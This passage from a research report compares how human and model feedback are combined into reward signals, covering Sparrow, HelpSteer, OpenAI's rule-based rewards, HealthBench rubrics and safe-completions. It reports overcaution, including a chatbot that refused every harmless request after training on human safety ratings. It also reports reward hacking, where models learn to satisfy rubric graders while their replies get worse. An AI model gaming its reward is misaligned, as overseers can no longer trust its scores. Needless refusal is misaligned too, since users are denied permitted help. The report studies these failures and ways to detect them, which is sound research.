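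InstructGPT therefore can't show whether training on flags works, but it does illustrate that a ranking made under one priority can't be converted into a ranking made under another. Contractors had to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because the team cared most about those. With flags for invented facts and harmful advice, a developer could have changed how much each flag counted and kept the data.

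### Sparrow's rules

DeepMind trained its chatbot Sparrow with a reward that included separate judgments. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) started from a 70-billion-parameter language model, let it search the web, and wrote 23 rules for it, such as "Do not offer financial advice".

Raters did two jobs. In one, they read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several possible next replies. In the other, they saw a single rule, tried to get the chatbot to break it in conversation, and reported whether it had.

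Balagopalan and colleagues call questions like "Did the chatbot break this rule?" normative, but for many of Sparrow's rules the answer amounts to a description. A rater who says that Sparrow broke the rule on financial advice is reporting that it gave financial advice. The rule against stereotypes and other "harmful generalising statements" requires more judgment, because the rater has to decide what counts as harmful. Raters who compared replies also answered some extra questions. One of these, which is close to purely descriptive, was whether the web page quoted beside a reply supported it.

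The researchers used the answers to train two kinds of reward model. A preference model scored replies by how much raters would like them, and the researchers also trained it on the answers about supporting evidence. A rule model took the conversation and the text of one rule and estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken that rule. During reinforcement learning, the researchers put the preference score and the average rule-following score on a common scale and added them to get Sparrow's reward. They also added programmed rewards for valid and concise replies.

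This is a weighted sum, so a high enough preference score could make up for a broken rule. The researchers combined the scores differently when Sparrow chose among eight candidate replies to a user. They multiplied a rescaled preference score by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the reply followed each rule, which lowers the score more for a single clear violation than an ordinary average would. If a reply certainly follows 22 rules and has a 1% chance of following the last, the ordinary average is 0.96 but the geometric mean is 0.82.

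Training on preferences alone made raters like Sparrow's replies much more than the original model's, but it also made Sparrow break more rules. Adding the rule reward reduced violations, as did adding adversarial conversations to the training data. Doing both gave the lowest violation rate, and raters still clearly preferred Sparrow to the original model. When people tried to make the final system break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations.

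The rule judgments evidently provided information that the preferences did not. But using them also added new data and a new objective, and a reward based on the single question "Is this harmful?" might have reduced violations too.

Glaese and colleagues partly tested that alternative. They collected 1,078 conversations. In about half, people tried to make the chatbot break one specific rule, and in the rest they tried to make it break a general rule against statements "that could be considered harmful". Other raters then judged the conversations against every rule. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa), was 0.53 on whether a conversation broke any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it broke the general rule.

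The researchers also trained two classifiers to detect whether a conversation broke any rule. Both learned from the same rule-by-rule labels, but one received the text of each rule while the other learned only whether any rule had been broken. The table shows the chance that each classifier gives a higher score to a random conversation with a violation than to a random one without.

| Training data | Classifier that reads each rule | General classifier |
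|---|---|---|
| All | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Half | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The classifier given the rules did better with half the data than the general one did with all of it. Some of this advantage may come from the method, because the researchers adapted the language model differently for the two classifiers. The comparison is also more about how specific the labels are than whether they are descriptive. "Offers financial advice" is both more specific and more descriptive than "harmful", so the experiment can't show which property helped.

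Asking about specific rules had drawbacks too. At least 19 of the conversations aimed at the general rule revealed harms that no specific rule covered, the same missing-feature problem as in the weighted sum for warfarin. Sparrow also failed to improve on some of the listed rules, including those on medical advice, legal advice and insults. Glaese and colleagues suggest several reasons. They had collected less data on these rules to protect raters' well-being, and Sparrow often found persuasive web pages to support a bad answer. Many of the raters who compared replies had also never worked with the rules, so they may have unknowingly preferred replies that broke them. If so, the preference reward would have worked against the rule reward.

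A rater who judges one conversation also can't see a pattern that appears only across thousands of conversations. Sparrow had a rule against stereotypes, yet reinforcement learning raised its bias score from 0.06 to 0.10 on Winogender, a test of how models link pronouns to occupations. A score of 0 means an even balance, and 1 means the model always chooses the stereotype.

### Marking the place and type of each error

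Raters can also mark where in a reply something went wrong. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, using questions that need answers of several sentences. Their model, T5-large, was small even then and answered from Wikipedia passages supplied with each question.

A rater saw the question, the passages, a human-written reference answer and the model's answer. The rater then highlighted each stretch of the model's answer that was irrelevant, repetitive, incoherent, inconsistent with the passages or impossible to verify from them, marked sentences in the passages that the answer should have used, and finally wrote a corrected version.

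Calling these "errors" is evaluative, but the instructions made most of them nearly descriptive. Whether a claim contradicts a passage doesn't depend on what the rater wants. Relevance ordinarily does depend on that, so under the instructions, background information counted as crucial if the reference answer used it. Whoever wrote the reference answer had therefore already made much of the value judgment.

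Wu and colleagues trained three reward models. The first gave each clause +1 if it predicted no irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, and −1 otherwise. The second did the same for factual errors in each sentence. The third scored the whole answer for completeness. It learned to do this from pairs of answers that the researchers ranked automatically using the raters' corrections. The three rewards had weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3, respectively. The language model received the first two at the end of each clause or sentence rather than at the end of the answer.

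For example, a two-sentence answer might be fully accurate but have one irrelevant clause out of four. The relevance model contributes 0.3 × (3 − 1) = 0.6 and the factual model contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, so the total is 1.6 plus 0.3 times the completeness score.

For comparison, the same workers read four answers to each question and said which answer in each pair was better. The researchers then trained another model on these preferences in the usual way. The detailed feedback took about as long to collect as the preferences, around six minutes per question.

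On 200 test questions, raters found fewer factual errors and fewer irrelevant or repetitive passages in the answers of the model trained on error marks than in those of the model trained on preferences. The model trained on preferences did worse on relevance and repetition than the model both started from. Raters judged the answers of the model trained on error marks more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied.

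The result for overall quality was much closer. The model trained on error marks won 30.5% of the comparisons (61) and lost 24.5% (49). If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time. Training on error marks clearly reduced the errors that raters had marked, but the evidence that people liked the answers better overall is weak.

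The reward models themselves differed more. The completeness model picked the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time, while the preference model predicted the workers' choices only 57.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that judging a long answer as a whole is more ambiguous. The factual model was 77.8% accurate, but about 68% of the sentences in its training data had no factual error, so a model that always answered "no error" would probably have come fairly close.

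The experiment also shows how a combination rule can be used to control a language model's behavior. Wu and colleagues changed only the weight on relevance and retrained the model, without collecting new ratings. The table gives the results, as scored by their own reward models.

| Weight on relevance | Length compared with the middle setting | Clauses free of relevance errors | Sentences free of factual errors | Completeness score |
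|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 76% | 64% | 76% | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 51% | 82% | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 111% | 43% | 86% | 0.24 |

The formula helps explain why such a small change in weight had such a large effect. Suppose the language model adds a true but irrelevant sentence with two clauses. The factual reward model adds 0.5 to the reward, and the relevance reward model subtracts twice its weight. The sentence therefore lowers the total reward by 0.3 at a relevance weight of 0.4 and by 0.1 at 0.3, but raises it by 0.1 at 0.2. When Dawes found that weights hardly matter, he assumed that the features weren't negatively correlated, but here relevance and completeness conflicted.

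Removing the relevance reward model entirely made answers 76% longer, because the language model copied long stretches of the passages. Without the factual reward model, it gave short answers that contained made-up information.

These results don't isolate the effect of the kind of feedback, because the error marks also showed where the language model's mistakes were. Another experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that this extra detail matters a good deal. They trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using an automatic toxicity detector that scored either the whole text or the change in toxicity after each sentence. The average worst-case toxicity was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with a single score and 0.081 with a score per sentence. Both versions used the same detector, so the same kind of feedback became much more effective when it was given more often. More frequent feedback could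 also account for much of the advantage of error marks in question answering.

### NVIDIA's attribute scores

The HelpSteer datasets from the chip maker NVIDIA apply to whole replies, as InstructGPT's flags did, but use scales. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, had about 200 people score 37,120 replies from 0 to 4 on five attributes:

- **Helpfulness** is an overall evaluative rating.
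- **Correctness** means that the reply includes all the pertinent facts and has no errors. It is partly descriptive, but the rater has to decide which facts are pertinent.
- **Coherence** covers consistency and clarity, and more is nearly always better.
- **Complexity** is whether anyone with basic language skills could have written the reply or only an expert. It is mostly descriptive.
- **Verbosity** is the amount of detail, and is also mostly descriptive.

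Wang and colleagues hoped that separate scores would stop models from treating length as quality. In a regression, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together explained 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness, which the team considered a comprehensive account of what makes replies helpful. Correctness alone explained 72.7%, the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness, so the other three attributes added only about 0.3 percentage points.

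The halo effect could explain this overlap, but so could the scales' similar meanings, since a reply that includes every relevant fact is helpful almost by definition.

In SteerLM, HelpSteer's training method, one model learns to predict the attribute scores and labels a large collection of replies with them. The language model then learns to write replies that match a given set of scores, rather than to maximize a single reward. Users request the scores they want, so they decide how to weigh the attributes when they use the model, instead of developers fixing the weights during training. For most of their tests, Wang and colleagues requested the maximum on all five attributes, including verbosity. The resulting model scored 7.54 out of 10 on MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions graded by GPT-4. That was the best result in 2023 for an open model trained without data from a stronger model.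 The competing models differed in many other ways, so the ranking is little evidence of what the attributes contributed.

The next version kept the five attributes and changed nearly everything else. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, used replies from stronger models, had at least three people score each reply instead of one, and discarded about half of all the annotations in the course of checking them. The reward model now predicted all five scores, and a weighted sum turned them into one number. The team tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts with a better and a worse reply to each. These are the results for Llama 3 70B, trained on four datasets:

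| Training data | What people supplied | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Five attribute scores | 88.8% |
| Open Assistant | Scores for quality, creativity and humour, among others | 79.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Preferences | 73.9% |
| HelpSteer | Five attribute scores | 66.1% |

The two HelpSteer datasets came first and last, although both use the same five attributes. The gap of almost 23 points between them must therefore come from the prompts, the replies and the care taken over the ratings. Comparing datasets that differ in all these ways, such as HelpSteer2 and HH-RLHF, can't show that attribute scores are better than preferences.

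Wang and colleagues nonetheless credited part of the result to the attributes, arguing that a model that has to predict verbosity separately can tell it apart from quality. But the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was only 0.06 in HelpSteer2, down from 0.26 in HelpSteer. If raters' helpfulness scores barely depend on length, a model trained on those scores alone is unlikely to learn to reward length.

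### Ratings against preferences on the same replies

A few months later, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) provided a better test. It released annotators' preferences for the same pairs of replies. After scoring both replies on the five attributes, each annotator chose the better one, rated it slightly better, better or much better, and wrote down their reasons. Ties were not allowed. The researchers then trained reward models on different parts of this data, all starting from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

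| Human judgments used | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| All five attribute scores | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness scores only | 93.0 |
| Preferences, ignoring their strength | 91.5 |
| Preferences, with strong ones counting for more | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness scores first, then preferences by strength | 93.7 |
| Preferences with written reasons | 88.1 |

Wang and colleagues concluded that ratings and preferences work about equally well if the training method uses the strength of the preferences. Helpfulness scores and preferences are both evaluative, so this result concerns the format of the answer. Using both gave a further gain, perhaps because they are not quite redundant. When two replies had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time.

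The top two rows are more relevant to decomposed feedback because the replies, annotators and starting model were the same. Adding four more detailed scores lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. The model with all five scores was better at telling great replies from good ones (85.5 against 84.2) but worse at ordinary chat, safety and reasoning. These results show no sign of the benefit that the HelpSteer2 team had expected from the extra attributes, though the difference is too small and inconsistent across categories to conclude that they do harm.

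The written reasons did not help either. A model trained to write an annotator's reasons before naming the better reply scored 88.1, while one trained only to name the better reply scored 90.0. The reasons were free text, and the training set had fewer than 7,000 pairs. Wang and colleagues note that a more structured format might give a different result.

The best reward model of the series up to that point used helpfulness scores and preferences, but not scores for correctness, coherence, complexity or verbosity. After a small further adjustment it reached 94.1, and the team used it to train Llama 3.1 70B Instruct by reinforcement learning. The training raised Llama's score on Arena Hard, an automated test judged by a language model, from 55.7 to 85.0, and made its replies on MT Bench 27% longer. Wang and colleagues think the extra text was meaningful because the trained model did well on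 another test that corrects for length. Without a matching model trained on all five scores, nobody can tell whether a separate penalty for verbosity would have kept the gain with shorter replies.

The series continued with *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human preferences across many tasks and languages. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), by other researchers, treats the five scores as targets that differ between users, so one person's ideal reply might score low on verbosity and another's high. The aim is to find the reply closest to a given target, rather than to apply a single weighting to everyone. *ORBIT* (2026) steers a model towards helpful, coherent and concise replies without further training. It uses HelpSteer's questions but not its human ratings, and derives the three steering directions from contrasting pairs of prompts.

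### Several feedback types in simulated control

All of these projects used one or two kinds of feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and preferences between descriptions. The researchers tested them in ten simulated tasks, such as making a robot walk or a car merge into traffic. They generated the feedback an ideal rater would give, rather than collecting it from people, using the true reward already defined for each task and expert models trained on that reward.

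Reward models trained on descriptions, or on preferences between them, generally produced the best-performing agents. Descriptions also held up comparatively well when the researchers added random errors. However, these results do not strongly support descriptive feedback as this report uses the term, because the descriptions were evaluative. Metz and colleagues grouped similar situations and actions into clusters and attached the average true reward to each cluster, so each description gave the value of a type of behaviour rather than of one instance. A human version would be "moves like these are worth 3 points". In the warfarin example, the equivalent is saying how much naming the interaction is worth, which is the weight in a combination rule, rather than reporting that a reply names it.

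Descriptive feedback was also more precise than the alternatives. A rating compressed 50 steps of behaviour into a whole number from 1 to 10, whereas a description gave an exact average for a narrow group of single steps. This precision alone could explain the better results. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that real people would find it hard to give such descriptions.

Averaging the reward models for all six feedback types matched the best single type on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, but on a two-legged walker it did no better than the average type, and sometimes worse.

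They also found that how closely a learned reward matched the true one poorly predicted how well the agent performed. In one task the agent did badly despite a close match, and in another it came near expert level despite a loose one. Simulated robots are very different from chatbots, but this is a reason to read the HelpSteer results with caution, since a half-point difference on RewardBench may not mean a difference in the model that a developer would end up with.

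### What the comparisons hold constant

To show that asking raters for descriptions rather than evaluations improved a result, a researcher would have to change only the kind of question. The main comparisons all either changed other things as well or changed something else instead.

| Comparison | Held constant | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Glaese and colleagues: preferences with and without a rule reward | Original model, preference data | A second objective with its own data |
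| Wu and colleagues: error marks or preferences | Workers, time per question, starting model | Location of errors, frequency of rewards, corrected answers, number of answers read |
| Wang and colleagues: five scores or helpfulness alone | Replies, annotators, starting model | Four more scores, only two of them mostly descriptive |
| Metz and colleagues: descriptions or ratings | True reward of each task | Precision of the feedback and the amount of behaviour it covers |

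The Sparrow and error-mark experiments are reasonable evidence that more detailed feedback reduces the specific faults it covers. A developer who mainly wants fewer invented facts may not care whether the detail or the descriptive wording caused the improvement. The distinction matters more to someone who wants a different group of people to make the value judgments, because detailed feedback can still depend heavily on the raters' own values.

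None of the experiments above separates the two. An experiment that did would randomly assign raters to two groups and show both the same replies. One group would answer, for example, five descriptive items ("names the interaction"), and the other would answer five equally specific evaluative items ("deals well with the interaction"). Both groups would have the same amount of time, and their answers would contribute to the reward at the end of the reply through rules fitted in the same way. The researchers would then train a language model on each set of answers and ask people who had seen neither form to compare the models' replies.

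## Training with checklists that a model answers

During reinforcement learning, a model may write hundreds of thousands of replies, far more than people can check against a list. For Sparrow, DeepMind collected human judgments about broken rules and trained a rule model to imitate them. Most later projects instead use an existing language model, the grader model, to check whether each item is true of a reply. At least in the simplest schemes, people still write the items and decide how much each one counts. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes this as separating the choice of desirable behaviour from the assessment of whether a reply shows it.

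### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests briefly and politely while answering harmless ones that only sound dangerous, such as how to steal a base in baseball. The OpenAI team had found such distinctions hard to convey to annotators. When ranking replies to messages about self-harm, some annotators favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't have helped people in other countries.

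The team first decided what kind of reply each request should get. A request for criminal advice gets a hard refusal, which is a short apology and a statement that the chatbot can't help. Someone who wants to harm themselves gets a soft refusal, which also acknowledges their feelings and encourages them to seek help. A harmless request gets a full answer.

Next, the team wrote 21 yes/no propositions about replies, such as "contains a short apology", and rules that sort replies into five classes, from ideal to disallowed, according to which propositions are true. The grader reports whether a proposition is true, and the rules determine whether that counts for or against the reply. For example, a soft refusal has to encourage the user to get professional help, but doing so in a hard refusal is a flaw.

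For each proposition, the grader reads instructions and examples and then answers yes or no. The team used the probability that the grader assigned to "yes" rather than the answer itself. They also calculated a probability for each class, by multiplying the probabilities of the propositions that define it and rescaling so that the five classes added up to 1. If an ideal hard refusal required only an apology (0.90), a statement of inability (0.95) and no additional content (0.80), its probability before rescaling would be 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.68. These probabilities are the features, φ, in a weighted sum:

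total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

The helpfulness reward comes from an ordinary reward model, which learned from people's preferences among replies to harmless requests. It did not score refusals of dangerous requests any higher than replies that fulfilled them, so the weights had to make up the difference. To find suitable weights, the team had a language model write four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a dangerous request, these might be an ideal refusal, two refusals with flaws such as judgmental language, and one reply with disallowed content. The rules rank the four replies, and the fitting procedure adjusts the weights to reduce this penalty for each pair:

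penalty = max(0, 1 + reward of the worse reply − reward of the better reply)

The penalty is zero once the better reply is at least one point ahead. If it leads by only 0.4, the penalty is 0.6.

Raters' preferences therefore played no part in deciding how dangerous requests should be handled. The weights reproduce a ranking that follows from OpenAI's rules, so this is a clear case of what Coyne calls extension. Each kind of reply had only about 20 weights, and roughly 300 prompts per category were enough to fit them.

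The scheme needed few human labels. OpenAI's researchers marked which propositions were true of 518 replies and used these labels to refine the grader's instructions, whereas DeepMind had collected more than 14,000 labelled conversations for Sparrow. The grader's average accuracy on the 518 replies rose with model size. The smallest of four models scored 44%, which is worse than random guessing, and the next two scored 68% and 75%. The largest, which was about the size of GPT-4, scored 94%. Training with larger graders also made the chatbot refuse fewer harmless requests, though its safety hardly changed.

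Some of the propositions are evaluative as well as descriptive. "Judgmental", for example, is a thick term, like "condescending". For the proposition labelled "helpful", the grader judges whether a reply is complete and accurate, and so has to decide what a complete answer would include.

| Proposition | Kind of rating | Accuracy of the largest grader |
|---|---|---|
| Includes a disclaimer | Descriptive | 99.1% |
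| Contains a short apology | Descriptive | 90.9% |
| Suggests specific solutions beyond seeking help | Descriptive | 86.2% |
| Uses insulting language | Both | 99.2% |
| Contains judgmental language | Both | 91.2% |
| Is complete and accurate ("helpful") | Mostly evaluative | 82.9% |

"Helpful" was the hardest of the 21 propositions for the largest grader, as expected if descriptive items are easier. The other rows show little pattern. The figure for insults is less impressive than it looks, because a grader that always said no would probably have scored about 98%. The smallest grader was right about insults only 2% of the time, which suggests that it nearly always said yes and that about 98% of the replies contained no insults.

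### Unsafe replies and unnecessary refusals

Mu and colleagues compared three versions of the chatbot. They trained the first on helpfulness data alone, added human safety ratings for the second, and replaced those ratings with the rule-based reward for the third. Researchers on the team then judged the replies without knowing which version produced them.

| Training | Replies without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | Combined score |
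|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, 2ab / (a + b), which is close to their ordinary average when they are similar. It treats the two kinds of failure about equally, which is itself a value judgment. The version trained on human ratings had 2.7 percentage points fewer unsafe replies than the rule-based version and 12.3 points more unnecessary refusals. Anyone who considers a point of unsafe replies more than about four and a half times as bad as a point of unnecessary refusals would choose the human ratings. The safety gap was similar on 790 dangerous prompts from real conversations. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta that was not used in the training, classified 98.8% of replies as safe with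 human ratings, 95.2% with rule-based rewards and 85.7% with neither.

The human ratings also worked badly at first. Annotators rated four replies to each prompt from 1 to 7, and the first chatbot trained on these ratings refused every harmless request in the test. Only a third of the harmless prompts had come with a low-rated refusal, so the reward model had seen too few examples of wrongful refusals. The team corrected this by adding refusals to the data by hand. Rule-based rewards avoid the problem because the grader can penalise an unnecessary refusal whenever the chatbot produces one during training. This practical advantage comes from grading replies as they appear, so a grader model giving overall ratings under the same policy could have had it too.

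The team also tried equally spaced weights, from 1 for an ideal reply down to −1 for a disallowed one. These generally caused more unnecessary refusals than the fitted weights. Multiplying the equally spaced weights by ten made the chatbot about as safe as the version trained on human ratings, with far fewer refusals. Multiplying every weight by ten would not have changed the ranking in the studies that Dawes described, but it matters here because the checklist score is weighed against a helpfulness reward.

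Mu and colleagues expect explicit rules to be harder to define for subjective tasks, such as writing a high-quality essay. They suggest using a checklist to cover specific requirements, such as avoiding slang, and human preferences to cover qualities such as overall coherence.

### Weights that predict people's preferences

A year earlier, *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) had fitted weights to people's choices rather than to a developer's rules. A language model scored each reply on 13 features, including factuality, readability, bias and excessive length. The researchers put the scores on a common scale and fitted the weights by logistic regression.

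The researchers tested the result with best-of-n sampling, a substitute for reinforcement learning that takes less compute. A model writes n replies, and a preference model picks the one it scores highest. A flaw in the preference model does more damage as n grows, because there are more chances that some reply will score highly because of it. The researchers trained two preference models on separate halves of the data and compared their scores for the winning replies. With n as high as 256, the scores from two compositional models stayed much closer together than those from two ordinary ones. In another experiment, an existing reward model stood in for the human rater, so the researchers knew the "true" score of each reply. The compositional models' scores again stayed closer to the true scores.

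When a compositional model selected the best of 16 candidate replies, Claude 2 preferred the selected reply to a randomly chosen candidate 74.2% of the time, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary preference model built from the same language model. On a second dataset, the rates were 58.0% and 56.4%, a difference within the margin of error.

This is better evidence for splitting up a judgment than for descriptive ratings, because most of the features, including helpfulness, are evaluative. Go and colleagues attribute the stability partly to the small number of weights (14, including one for length), which limits the model's ability to learn accidental patterns in the data. Any short list of features would offer the same protection, whether they were descriptive or evaluative.

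A checklist can also be made without experts. In *Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposed yes/no features by comparing texts, and an automatic procedure kept those that best helped another model predict the texts. Preference models using these features were about as accurate and robust as those using the features Go and colleagues wrote by hand. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) also fits weights to preferences and revises the list of criteria as it goes. Developers can see how much each criterion contributed to a score, but in both methods a program decides which criteria to include.

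### HealthBench and its points

A fixed list includes little that is specific to any particular question, so developers have turned to rubrics, a term from education for explicit sets of criteria, and often write a new one for each prompt. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls yes/no criteria "atomic" because the grader decides whether something is true, rather than to what degree.

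The best-known example is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. The rubrics average 11.4 criteria, according to *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026). *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion has a point value, which is negative for things a reply should avoid, and is marked as met or not met. A reply's score is the points it earned divided by the total of the positive points.

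A rubric for the warfarin question might give 10 points for explaining the bleeding risk and 5 for referring the user to a pharmacist, and subtract 8 for recommending a dose of ibuprofen. Reply A, the long and careful one, would earn all 15 points. Reply B, the one-line warning, would earn 10, or 67%. Reply C, which mentions the risk but then calls 400 mg safe, would earn 10 − 8 = 2 points, or 13%. The negative item separates B from C, which tied in the earlier weighted sum.

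HealthBench has 48,562 different criteria, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models. They cover areas including clinical accuracy, completeness, communication and following instructions. Whether a reply recommends calling an ambulance is a descriptive question, but criteria about communication quality are more likely to require evaluation. For one subset of 3,671 conversations, several physicians validated a common list of 34 criteria on critical behaviour such as emergency referrals. For the other conversations, the score depends more on what each rubric's writer thought to include.

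### Rubrics as rewards

Researchers soon used such rubrics for training as well as testing. Developers had made models much better at maths and programming by rewarding answers that software could verify, and rubrics offered a similar way to reward answers to questions without a single correct answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 replies, GPT-4o mini scored them against a rubric, and training made the replies with above-average scores more likely.

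Language models wrote most of the rubrics from reference answers, with 7 to 20 items in each. The Scale AI team then tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In the explicit version, the judge checked the items and a formula combined the answers, weighting essential items at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3, and items on avoiding common mistakes at 0.9. In the implicit version, the judge read the rubric and gave the reply a single score from 1 to 10.

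The implicit version did better overall. It beat a judge who scored replies from 1 to 10 without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A further experiment used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing:

| What the judge saw before giving an overall score | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt and the reply | 23.9% |
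| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The judge with no guidance was clearly the worst. Showing the judge a good answer helped almost as much as showing it a rubric that a model had written unaided. The rubrics based on reference answers did best, perhaps because they combine both kinds of help. The physicians' rubrics did no better than these, although physicians had also written the rubrics for the test.

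These are among the strongest comparisons between rubrics and plain overall scores, but they don't favour decomposed feedback as clearly as the 31% suggests. In every row of the table, the judge gave an evaluative rating of the whole reply, and the rubric only told it what to look for. When a formula combined the rubric items instead, the results were somewhat worse, and Gunjal and colleagues call fixed weights potentially brittle. HealthBench also measures how well replies satisfy rubrics, and GPT-4o mini both supplied the training rewards and marked the test. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more convincing, because a multiple-choice test has no rubric to satisfy.

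The content of the items mattered too. A fixed checklist with items such as "response is concise" did worse than rubrics for individual prompts because it missed what each question required. This is a reason to doubt that one short list of descriptive items would work for every prompt.

NVIDIA's *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started instead with human comments, from a dataset in which more than 7,000 people had written short reviews of chatbot replies. A language model turned the reviews into yes/no judgments on principles such as "accuracy of information", and had to quote the words in the review that supported each judgment. The team discarded helpfulness because it is an overall rating, and dropped principles that a reply only partly met. They then kept only the principles that every annotator of a reply had mentioned in similar words, which left roughly 100,000 of about 1.2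 million judgments.

Three volunteers checked 126 of the extracted judgments, and their majority answer agreed with 88.9% of them. Reward models trained on the judgments could outperform ordinary preference models trained on the same prompts and replies. They scored 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench, which both test whether a reward model recognises the better reply. The JudgeBench score was the highest on record in September 2025.

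The result fits the HelpSteer2 team's suspicion that written reasons would be more useful in a structured format. It provides less evidence about descriptive ratings, because the most common principles were clarity, accuracy and relevance, and a yes-or-no answer about whether a reply is clear is still largely an evaluation.

### Satisfying the list without improving

A grader's mistakes are more harmful in training than in a one-off test. Suppose a grader wrongly credits a criterion 5% of the time, and a model writes 16 replies to a prompt, none of which meets it. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one reply gets the credit is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. That reply then scores above the group average, so training favours whatever wording caused the mistake, and over many rounds such mistakes become systematic.

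*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found this kind of exploitation, with the training grader crediting criteria that stronger judges rejected. A better grader reduced the problem, but the trained model also exploited the rubric itself, which even a perfect grader can't prevent. Frontier models using the rubric rated the trained model's replies above those of the model it had started from, but judges of the same class preferred the original model's replies when they compared the two without a rubric.

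The rubrics mostly rewarded replies for including things, so factual precision, relevance and conciseness could get worse without lowering the score. For the warfarin question, a model could earn every point and then add a page of doubtful warnings about other drugs. This is another example of the missing-feature problem, but here there is also evidence that training can make a model worse overall. That evidence holds only if the judges without a rubric were right, and they were language models too.

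*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the first kind of exploitation during training. Every 20 steps, the training grader and a stronger model from another family both grade replies to unfamiliar prompts. A growing gap between their scores, or a growing share of criteria that only the training grader marks as met, is a warning sign. As a remedy, the paper proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each step so that the model doesn't keep training on the same rubric.

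Other methods change the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) rewrites and reweights criteria during training in response to the model's errors. These methods should catch gaps that show up as recognisable failures. But the criteria that shape the final model may differ from the ones people originally approved, although *MetaRubric* is designed to preserve the intent of the initial rubric.

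Exploitation doesn't always make replies longer. In the HealthBench experiments of *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation*, the correlation between a reply's length and its score stayed between −0.08 and 0.08 for every training method.

### OpenAI's safe-completions

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. Earlier training taught models either to answer a request or to refuse it. That works badly when the same question could come from a professional or a criminal, such as how to ignite fireworks from a distance. A general answer may be fine even if a detailed one would be dangerous.

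The new reward is the product of two scores between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The safety score is 1 for a reply that fully complies with OpenAI's policy, 0 for a severe violation and in between for borderline cases. The helpfulness score is high if the reply does what the user asked, or if it offers good alternatives and explains why it can't do more. Reward models produce both scores, which are evaluative ratings of the whole reply.

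Multiplication limits how far one quality can compensate for the other. Suppose one reply scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and another scores 0.5 for both. The first reply has the higher sum, 1.1 to 1.0, but the second has the higher product, 0.25 to 0.18. A dangerous reply with a safety score of 0 gets a total score of 0, but so does a perfectly safe refusal with a helpfulness score of 0. The credit for explanations and alternatives matters because it lets a refusal score higher than a dangerous answer.

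Yuan and colleagues tested this by training two otherwise identical models, one to refuse and one with the new method. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the other's. The reviewers judged the new model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Its unsafe replies tended to be less harmful. In automated grading, the new model gave slightly more unsafe replies to malicious requests about illicit activities, though these failures were probably less serious.

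The control model was trained to refuse, not on a checklist-based version of the new reward, so the experiment compares two goals for the chatbot rather than two kinds of rating. It does show that a developer can get good results from a combination rule that uses no descriptive ratings. The change of task may explain why the rule has none. A proper refusal has parts that are easy to list, such as an apology and a statement of inability. It is much harder to write a checklist for whether a partial answer would make a crime materially easier, because that depends on how much detail the answer gives and what else the reader needs.

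### Checking a reward model's reasons

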